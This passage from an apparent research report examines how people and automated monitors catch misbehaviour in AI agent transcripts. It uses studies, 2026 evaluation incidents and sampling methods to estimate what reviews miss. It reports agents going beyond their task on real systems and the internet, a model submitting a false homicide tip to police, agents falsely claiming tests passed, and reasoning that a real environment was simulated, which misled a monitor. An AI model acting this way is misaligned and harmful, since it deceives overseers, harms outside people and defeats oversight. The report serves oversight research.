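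In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested model assistance on a broader set of safety tasks. 416 paid online raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. The researchers took the most common answer of three raters. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence. In another, a model split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

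Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with divided questions. But on questions that the model got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with divided questions. Their accuracy rose on questions that the model got right. For oversight, the loss matters more than the gain, because evaluators are most useful where the model is wrong.

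Showing alternatives did not prevent the problem. On a deception test, when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was correct, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate picked the correct one. Raters did not know which answer was ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its rank. Perhaps the reasons given for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or the answers that models rank highly also seem plausible to people.

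Raters were also less likely to recognise unsafe agent plans when they had assistance. They judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided questions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance. This looks similar to the greater caution of the mammography readers. The comparisons were observational, so differences between the groups of raters may have contributed, and the raters were not safety evaluators.

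People's unaided judgements were still useful. On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and Claude Sonnet, the model used for comparison, was wrong. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other. But it is hard to know when to believe the person. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the two answers based on confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each setting after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

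### Showing evidence without a verdict

One remedy is to show people the aid's evidence but hide its verdict. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. Their fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations and judged whether each sentence was accurate. On its own, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided raters.

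However, people were more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident (71.3% versus 60.5%). When people decided those sentences and the model decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance, with different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Raters relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the model was right, without doing harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with this assistance, which implies that raters were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences.

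As raters gained practice, showing them evidence alone stopped helping, and some of the more leading forms of assistance made their ratings worse. A review team that adopts such a display should therefore test it again after a few months with the people who use it every day.

A transcript tool could apply the idea to the billing run by showing the instruction, the test command and the closing claim together, without labels such as "misleading" or "no problem found". A reader could then compare them in seconds. But the tool would first have to select the right passages, and if it left out the command, the instruction and the closing claim would look consistent. Readers can check Gemini's sentences against independent evidence on the web, but they seldom have such evidence to expose a bad selection from a transcript.

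### Judging before seeing the flag

Another remedy is to withhold the aid's output until the reader has made a decision. This is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an AI recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

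Telling people to look before they check automatic flags may not stop the flags from influencing their judgment. Readers in the 2004 mammography study were told to examine the X-rays in the normal way before checking the software's marks, but they didn't have to record a verdict first. They could easily revise an uncertain impression when they saw no mark.

The German system showed a warning only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious. The warning marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look. Radiologists saw it 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, about half the time. The 204 cancer diagnoses that followed equal 9% of the warnings shown. Eisemann and colleagues did not compare this design with one that shows the marks from the start, so the study shows that the procedure is workable but not that the order of steps caused the benefit.

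Reviewing the examinations in the warning category took a moderate amount of time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on each examination without any AI label. At 99 seconds each, the 2,233 examinations would take about 61 hours, or 18 minutes per cancer diagnosed. The average time was probably higher than the median, and the other radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

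Lowering an aid's threshold so that it misses less also adds marks, which can slow readers down. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study by Taib and colleagues, gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The researchers recommend reducing missed cancers without adding marks, which is hard to do by moving a threshold alone.

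Some tools show their findings only on request. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation where a reader points to a place on the X-ray and sees whether the software found anything there. In a transcript tool, a reader could click on the agent's claim that all tests passed and get a list of the test commands. This would help only readers who already doubted the claim.

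Reviewers who open a run because it was flagged can't judge it independently of the flag. A team could mix flagged and unflagged runs and reveal the flags only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict. In the earlier example, adding 300 unflagged transcripts to the 300 flagged ones would double the reading. Only 8 of the 9,700 unflagged runs are bad, so the added 300 would have about a one-in-four chance of including one. The main benefit would be that reviewers read the flagged 300 more carefully, but no published experiment has measured the size of that benefit for agent transcripts.

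## Interviews and incidents: how misbehaviour came to be noticed

Experimenters can count the faults that readers miss because they know where the faults are. In ordinary work nobody knows this, so the evidence on how people notice misbehaviour comes from developers' descriptions of their own habits and from accounts of incidents that somebody eventually found.

### How developers check an agent's work

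For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers talked most about checking finished work. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never set out to read its reasoning.

People who noticed problems during a run often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. UK AISI also found the model that was refusing through length, but length would not single out the billing run.

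For finished work, participants used four rules of thumb:

- The agent's plan shows what it did.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the output, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes is enough to reveal problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent in an area the developer doesn't know.

Any of these could lead a reviewer to pass the billing run. A plan for the run would probably have included the full test suite, and the test output shows 48 passes. One participant compared each piece of the agent's reasoning with what it did next and was satisfied if they matched. In message 141 they do match, because the agent wrote that it would skip the refund tests and then skipped them.

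Reading everything doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch problems either. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that they were no judge of Go. This fits Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that programming skill affected how many silent defects people caught. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This check can catch a mistake by one agent, but not one that both make.

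Some participants were much stricter. One read and approved every line, because colleagues' decisions depended on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. Participants relaxed their checks for prototypes, where less depended on the result.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the rules of thumb as necessary given the volume of work, not as laziness. This is fairly persuasive for developers, since a bug they miss may be discovered later when the program fails. A false statement in an old test transcript may never cause a failure that exposes it, so the same shortcuts are riskier for an evaluator.

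### Four engineers and one task

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use Cline, a coding agent. Each engineer asked it for a script that would find a particular sheet among several Excel files and copy data from it. They had no time limit.

Three of the four engineers read the agent's plan carefully, and the other skimmed it. Once the agent started writing and running code, two looked away from the screen until it produced results or asked a question. Another said of the text it had generated, "I'm not reading all of that", but did notice inconsistencies in the output and had the agent correct them. All four still accepted the code once the Excel file looked right.

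In a survey immediately afterwards, without access to the screen, none of the four participants could say how many functions the script contained, and two understood what the first function did. The question about the number of functions is harsh, since a careful reviewer could easily forget it. The researchers inferred the decline in engagement from their notes and the participants' comments, and they had no comparison group. People may pay less attention late in any task of this kind, with or without an agent.

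Small samples like these can show that a habit exists, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. If 30% of developers have a habit, the chance that a random group includes at least one of them is 99.8% for a group of 17 and 76% for a group of four. If 5% have it, the chances are 58% and 19%. Unanimity among four people is also weak evidence. If only 47% of engineers would fail the question about functions, all four participants would fail it about one time in twenty.

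Neither group was a random sample. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all four engineers worked at one company. Interviews also record only what people say they do. The developers in the larger study mostly gave agents small tasks, which need less live monitoring, and their work differs from that of an evaluator reading a run of several thousand messages. Still, the studies give reason to doubt that experienced people read a transcript closely just because they have it in front of them.

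### An alert from outside the transcripts

In July 2026, UK AISI carried out 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took actions on the live internet that went beyond their task and targeted real people and organisations. These actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

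On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found serious misconduct in one run. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run. Over the following hours and days, it reviewed all the runs using automatic scanning and expert reading, and catalogued 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

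The conduct was apparently easy to recognise once somebody had a reason to look. The alert pointed the team to a particular machine and time, a much stronger clue about where to look than a run's title or score. But the alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI accepts that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Reading a few transcripts at random might also have worked, because 10 of the 122 runs (8%) were affected. A random sample of ten runs would have included at least one affected run 59% of the time. Nine of the affected runs came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and a random sample of five of that model's 43 runs would have included at least one of them 71% of the time. The reader would still have had to reach the right passage. Some of the runs may also have been unfinished, and a team would reasonably wait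 for an evaluation to end before reviewing it.

People outside UK AISI helped limit the damage. The maintainer of a public software project refused a contribution from one of the agents, apparently before AISI knew anything was wrong. AISI has some of the most developed transcript review tools of any evaluator, but they could not help until someone used them on these runs.

The count of 19 actions depends on how one divides the conduct. AISI explains that the actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent and were not separate incidents. Seventeen involved Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Different readers' counts of runs are easier to compare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also puts the number of runs at nine of 43 for Mythos 5, though Anthropic may have started from AISI's list.

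AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident. In August it began auditing past evaluations for similar conduct that nobody had noticed. By 1 October it had introduced live monitoring of evaluations and could resume most of its work, as it reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What later reading changed

On a first reading of a transcript, evaluators can establish what an agent did but misjudge its significance. In August, AISI had mixed evidence and could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

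AISI returned to the question in October with an investigation it described as a study of how failures of alignment had contributed. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it has been given. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the technical work in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the evaluation in simulation and questioned the model about its scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

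Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the agent's reasoning contains a sentence such as "this is only a simulation". A reviewer might otherwise accept that sentence as an innocent explanation and move on. The advice is sound, but following it doesn't establish what the model believed, and a simulated replication may not produce the same behaviour as the original test.

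On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It called them closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open and the models' reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased, since the models had considerable evidence that the systems were real. It also accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

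In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the most serious incident, without anything that came before it. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to read the outputs as signs of a real system. The result may not carry over to people, because the readers were models and the missing context included more than the agent's commentary. Still, it is a reason to try a display that shows commands and outputs before revealing the agent's reasoning.

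The same reasoning could mislead an automatic check. Anthropic tested new monitors that review the models' reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably in its tests.

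### Cases that Anthropic found late

Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access.

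Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. METR contributed indirectly, because Anthropic had to establish which transcripts existed before handing them over, and in doing so found the ones the search had left out.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of "similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic published a list of less severe cases.

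Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In others, it reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases identified so far to be minimal, and notified every government agency involved.

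In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it entered a false tip about an unsolved murder in a form on a Philadelphia police website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the website contained no description.

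A reviewer could have opened this transcript and seen nothing wrong. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, so a reviewer using a rubric based on them might have labelled the transcript "no violation". To recognise the problem, the reviewer had to notice that the form went to the police and that the model could not have witnessed anything.

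The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the tip was submitted 81 days before they were told, which is closer to three months. Fortune does not report when Anthropic first found the run, so its dates don't show how much of the delay was in detecting the tip and how much in reporting it.

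Anthropic had carried out two large reviews in the meantime. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes running automatic monitors over recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. The monitors looked for models escaping a closed test environment and for faults in how the environments were set up. That description does not cover a run in which a released model was supposed to use ordinary web pages.

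The wider scan is harder to interpret because it included many evaluations unrelated to hacking. If the police run was in the collection, the first pass should have flagged it for Claude to review, since the run's task took place on a web page. Claude may then have passed over it, or a person may have reviewed it and judged it less serious than the known incidents. Anthropic's September statement would be accurate in either case, or if the run was never in the collection.

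Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", which implies that it was not yet confident enough in the monitoring.

### What METR saw that the public did not

In October 2026, METR, an outside organisation, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

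METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. Since the examples are not public, nobody else can check whether they justify METR's lower opinion of the monitoring. But the difference is a reason to be cautious about judging a monitoring system from the cases its owner chooses to publish.

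METR also has an agreement to investigate the four hacking-test incidents. Anthropic has promised it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for cases the company did not select. Employees may share confidential information with METR, which could be as useful as the transcripts because transcripts don't record who read them. The first phase lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

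### Three causes of delay

Misbehaviour can go unreported because nobody read the transcript, because a search tool missed the relevant passage, or because a reader saw the passage and did not escalate it. Reviewing more transcripts addresses the first problem, and a better search tool addresses the second. Readers who see a passage but don't escalate it may need clearer rules about what to report.

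| Case | Time before the evaluator noticed | How it came to light | Cause that the public accounts support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | Up to three days | Network alert | Nobody had looked yet |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January 2026 | About seven months | Assembling transcripts for METR | A search left out the transcripts, so nobody looked |
| False police tip, July 2026 | At most 81 days | Anthropic's own investigation | The published dates fit all three |

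The first two causes can overlap, as they did in the January incident. The search missed a whole set of transcripts, so nobody read any of them. Scanner accuracy made no difference, because Anthropic hadn't run a scanner on that set.

The third cause, a reader seeing the conduct and letting it pass, is the hardest to detect from outside. AISI's account mentions no such case, but an organisation might not know of one or might prefer not to publish it. The nearest documented example is in Anthropic's report of 30 July. Its staff had found and disclosed the incidents, but they first classed them as operational failures and later called them misalignment. Such failures are plausible, since some participants in the first Magentic-UI study noticed a problem and accepted it.

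A record of who opened each transcript and what they concluded would answer many of these questions. For the police tip, it would show whether a scanner processed the run in July and raised a flag, and whether anybody closed that flag without acting. An evaluator could publish this record for a single case without releasing the transcript.

Known incidents are also a biased sample of what reviewers miss. The cases here all reached real systems or websites, where they could leave traces such as network traffic or entries in other people's records. Anthropic's largest searches looked for signs of internet access because it already knew about that problem. A false claim about a test suite produces no unusual traffic and gives outsiders no reason to complain.

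Suppose 100 runs contain misconduct, 20 of them involving outside systems and 80 involving false reports. If half of the first group and 5% of the second become public, the known cases will be 10 involving outside systems and four false reports. False reports would then make up 29% of known cases but 80% of all cases. These numbers are invented, and no published incident record allows anyone to estimate the true ones. Planted test cases avoid this problem because the team knows how many it planted.

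## Estimating what a review missed and reporting it

Public incidents are a biased sample, so a team has to estimate its own misses. It can read some of the transcripts it set aside, plant cases whose answers it knows, or compare the findings of reviewers who worked separately. Its report should include these estimates, because saying that a review found nothing means little without them.

### Sampling the transcripts that nobody flagged

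Lawyers check a document search with an elusion test, in which they draw a random sample from the documents they set aside and count the relevant ones. According to the law firm Sidley, a US court's special master defined the set-aside documents to include those that reviewers opened and rejected as well as those that matched no search term.

Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm that 60 of them are bad. The reviewers then read 300 of the other 9,800, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the pool were bad, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts were all good would be about (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

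(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a random sample of n transcripts contains no bad ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad transcripts is about 3/n. With n = 300, the bound is 1%, or 98 of the 9,800 transcripts sampled from. The scanner may therefore have missed 98 bad transcripts and found only 60 of 158, a recall of 38%.

To claim 90% recall, the team would have to rule out seven or more missed cases, since 60/67 is just under 90%. The rule of three gives a sample size of 4,410 transcripts, which is more than necessary because the rule assumes an infinite pool. In a finite pool, each transcript the team reads leaves fewer that could be missed cases. Under the rule, the team would have to allow for three missed cases even after reading all 9,800 transcripts.

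| Recall the team wants to support | Missed cases it can allow | Clean transcripts needed, rule of three | Clean transcripts needed, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 490 | 470 |
| 75% | 20 | 1,470 | 1,300 |
| 90% | 6 | 4,410 | 3,410 |
| 95% | 3 | 9,310 | 5,170 |

Having read 300, the team needs about 3,100 more for 90%, provided that all of them are clean.

These figures hold only if readers recognise every bad transcript they open. To allow for missed violations, Mohl and colleagues multiply p by the reader's recall. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, a perfect reader needs 59 clean transcripts and a reader who misses half the violations needs 119. (For a rate of 2.5%, the formula gives 119 and 239. The paper gives 99 and 199, which are the correct numbers for 3%.) If the readers in the example recognise 65% of bad transcripts, the upper bound on missed cases rises from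 98 to about 151, and the review's recall could be as low as 28%.

Legal reviewers often start from a standard sample size instead of the claim they want to support. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, the number that gives a 2% margin of error with 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that stating the size of the random sample would be more direct. The objection matters even more for rare misconduct, because a 2% margin on 9,800 transcripts is 196, over three times the number of confirmed cases. The sample would still be useful, because if 2,400 transcripts were all clean, the rule of three would support a recall of 83%.

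The precision of a recall estimate also depends on how many cases the review has already found. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in an elusion sample of 1,078. That implies between 60 and 810 relevant documents in the discard pile, and a recall of 83% to 99%. The same result in the transcript example would imply between 6 and 79 missed cases, and a recall of 43% to 91%. The recall range is wider because the team had confirmed only 60 cases, while the legal reviewers had found roughly 4,000 documents.

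The confirmed cases need checking too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. If 10 of the 60 confirmed cases were mistakes, estimated recall would fall from 38% to 34%. Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) examines ways to calculate a range for recall when both groups are sampled.

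Teams can read flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates, as long as they weight the results. Mohl and colleagues aimed to grade 25 of each for every benchmark. In the transcripts they read, people confirmed 20 cases of one kind of flaw, ambiguous answer formats, and the GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged 14 of them. The scanner's estimated recall was 25% after weighting (95% interval 13% to 51%), compared with 70% before, because each unflagged transcript they read represented many that they hadn't read.

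### Planting known cases

Airport X-ray systems occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and record whether the screener reports it. The system then displays whether the threat was artificial. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these inserted pictures, shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. About 2.9% of bag images contained one.

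Scores on planted images predicted performance on real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

It takes many planted images to tell good screeners from bad ones. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. If 2.9% of transcripts were planted, a reviewer would have to read about 3,400 to see 100 planted cases. Evaluation teams probably can't score individual reviewers this way, but they can pool results across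 reviewers. If a team plants 50 cases and its reviewers catch 35, its estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 81%.

Whether planting cases improves detection is less certain. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better or had got used to the images. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence of improvement, since people miss fewer rare targets when known targets with feedback are mixed in. One explanation, suggested by *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), is that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms, which makes them too reluctant to report targets when targets are rare. The experiment used false feedback to change how many misses participants thought they had made. Transcript reviewers normally hear about their false alarms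 but almost never about their misses. Feedback on planted cases could correct that imbalance, though it might also produce more false alarms.

A common objection to planted cases is that they are easier to find than real ones. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether visible flaws in the planted images explain the difference, using 600 images and 83 screeners. Detection was 6.5 percentage points higher for threats that lined up badly with the other objects in a bag, but only about one image in six had this flaw. Without it, the overall miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that appeared to pass through another object were no easier to find. The effect of these flaws therefore seems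 too small to explain most of the gap, and planted threats may be easier for other reasons, such as the items chosen.

Transcripts have the same problem. Mohl and colleagues tried to create violations by changing tasks and prompts, for example by giving agents the correct solution. The agents often ignored it and did the work honestly, so there was no violation to find. When agents were instructed to reveal that they had the solution, the scanners almost always flagged the transcripts, but real misconduct would seldom look like that. A team that measured its recall on such cases would overestimate how much real misconduct it catches.

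Small edits to real transcripts should be harder to spot. An agent that skipped the refund tests might report, "Full test suite passes, except the refund tests, which I skipped." Deleting everything after "passes" would turn this honest run into one like the billing run, while leaving every command and output genuine. The editor would then have to check that no later message mentions the skipped tests. Teams should also leave some planted cases unannounced. Buser and colleagues caution that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image, which is one reason airports still need covert tests.

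### Comparing reviewers who worked separately

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two reviewers who read the same transcripts can use this method, called capture-recapture. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of real cases that each reviewer finds, and m the number that both find. If the second reviewer is equally likely to find a case whether or not the first did, then m/n₁ estimates the second reviewer's recall. The estimated total is

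N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 cases, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together they have found 18, so about 12 remain. If 8 cases were the same, the estimated total would be 15, and they would have found 14 of them.

The formula assumes that reviewers find cases independently, which is its weak point because some cases are easy for everyone to find. If 10 of 30 cases are so obvious that both reviewers find them, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding any of the other 20, each finds 14 on average and they share 10.8. The formula gives about 18 cases instead of 30. Reviewers who see the same flags or summaries will overlap even more.

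Mohl and colleagues' published results can be used to test the method on two scanners with identical prompts. In the transcripts that people graded for improper access to answers, GPT-5.4 found 52 real cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32. Together they found 53, so both found 31 of them. Capture-recapture gives 52 × 32 / 31, or about 54 cases, which suggests that the scanners missed only one, but people had confirmed 62. The estimate is also too low for the other three kinds of flaw, by one to three cases.

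A team should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, unless its reviewers tend to find different kinds of case, which would make the estimate too high. The assumption that the reviews are independent is more plausible if they use different methods. For example, one reviewer could read raw logs while a fixed rule compares test commands with closing claims. But counting overlap can't reveal a kind of misconduct that neither method can detect.

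### How analysts' choices change a finding

Two teams that find the same passages may still report different results, because analysts make many reasonable choices after seeing the data, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) explains that these choices can invalidate a significance test even if the analyst ran only one, because the data influenced which test they ran. It cites a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues in which separate teams analysed the same question. The analytic features the researchers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

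Readers can't easily spot the problem in a finished report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents reached opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of their methods and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that ten published papers gave little or no space to many of the choices that mattered most, though the data often supported the important choices that authors had explained.

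A transcript review has at least four such choices: the judge model, the rubric, the unit of analysis and the examples. The table shows how the first two affected scores in the work of Mohl and colleagues. People and two judge models scored the same 298 transcripts for improper access to answers on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means a potential violation and 2 means a clear one. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

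| Scored by | Share with a clear violation (2 or more) | Share with at least a potential violation (1 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 36% |

An evaluator could accurately report either that Sonnet 4.6 found possible violations in over a third of runs or that it found clear violations in a tenth of them. The judges also agreed less than the totals in the first column suggest, because they often flagged different transcripts.

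Different judges can also misunderstand a task in different ways. On a customer service test, GPT-5.4 treated an ordinary message from the customer as leaked information and gave it the maximum score, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader gave it zero. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tried three judge models for one scanner and reports that the choice "proved consequential". It then used a single judge for every agent, which keeps the measurements on one scale but repeats that judge's mistakes throughout. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole scanner whenever the judge model changes, and note that judges sometimes favour output from similar models.

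The unit of analysis can make the same conduct seem common or rare. In the July incident, UK AISI could have reported 19 actions, 10 of 122 runs, or two of seven models. All three counts are correct, but only runs and models have an obvious total to divide by.

One remedy is to choose the judge, threshold and unit before looking at the results. Another is to run the analysis under every reasonable combination of these choices and report the range, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. With two judges, two thresholds and two units, this gives eight results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes a related measure, the m-value, which is the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In the immigration study it reanalysed, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of plausible results. A multiverse analysis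 shows how fragile a finding is, but it can't correct an error that every version shares, such as a judge that never receives the agent's commands.

### Single episodes and claims about scheming

The choice of example probably influences readers most, because people remember a vivid transcript better than a percentage. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) warn against relying on such examples to show that AI systems are scheming, which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

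A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers took it as evidence of language, but they hadn't counted how often she made meaningless combinations. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

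Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in the story that GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to them about being blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser, and the transcript isn't public. They also criticise a study of models cheating at chess, because its definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves. But they accept its claim that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

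They recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions, and comparing it with a control condition. They use a tennis analogy to answer the objection that one example is enough when the worst case is catastrophic. If a player wrongly calls a ball out once, an observer can't tell whether the player cheated or made an honest mistake, and needs to know whether it happens again.

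This is a strong argument against inferring a motive or a rate from one transcript, but a weaker one against publishing the transcript. One confirmed case refutes the claim that a model never does something and gives other evaluators something specific to search for. Rare behaviour also matters when people use a model on a large scale. If an agent deletes a user's files once in 1,000 test runs, the best estimate for a million similar runs is 1,000 deletions. The 95% interval is wide, from about 25 to 5,600, but even 25 deletions might justify a warning.

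Summerfield and colleagues accept part of this case, agreeing that examples help readers judge potential harm and that releasing a less rigorous report early is sometimes warranted because models change within months. Their objection to contrived fictional scenarios is weaker for the 2026 incidents, in which agents acted on real systems, but their warning about motive still applies. UK AISI followed its incident report with simulated replications, which is a good way to make a serious incident public quickly and investigate its cause afterwards.

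### What evaluation reports disclose

System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, often summarise such evidence in a sentence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in its summary that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". To assess that claim, a reader needs to know how likely the tests were to reveal such a property. The earlier card for Mythos 5 instead describes the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Such a comparison can hold even when the judge has poor recall, but only if both models faced the same judge, rubric and tests, and the judge missed about the same share of cases for each. In the summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic adds that external testing by METR agreed with its assessment of risk from automated AI research. How much weight that agreement adds depends on whether METR chose its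 own tests and transcripts.

Three other reports from 2026 give figures that a reader can check.

| | Mohl and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues | Anthropic's September scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts scanned | 256 to 1,081 for each kind of flaw | 1,247 | About 481 million |
| Who checked them | People, who made 742 gradings | One researcher, who labelled a validation set of 400 | Claude, which reviewed 9.2 million |
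| How they were chosen | At random from flagged and unflagged groups | From several models and types of test | Flagged by a first pass |
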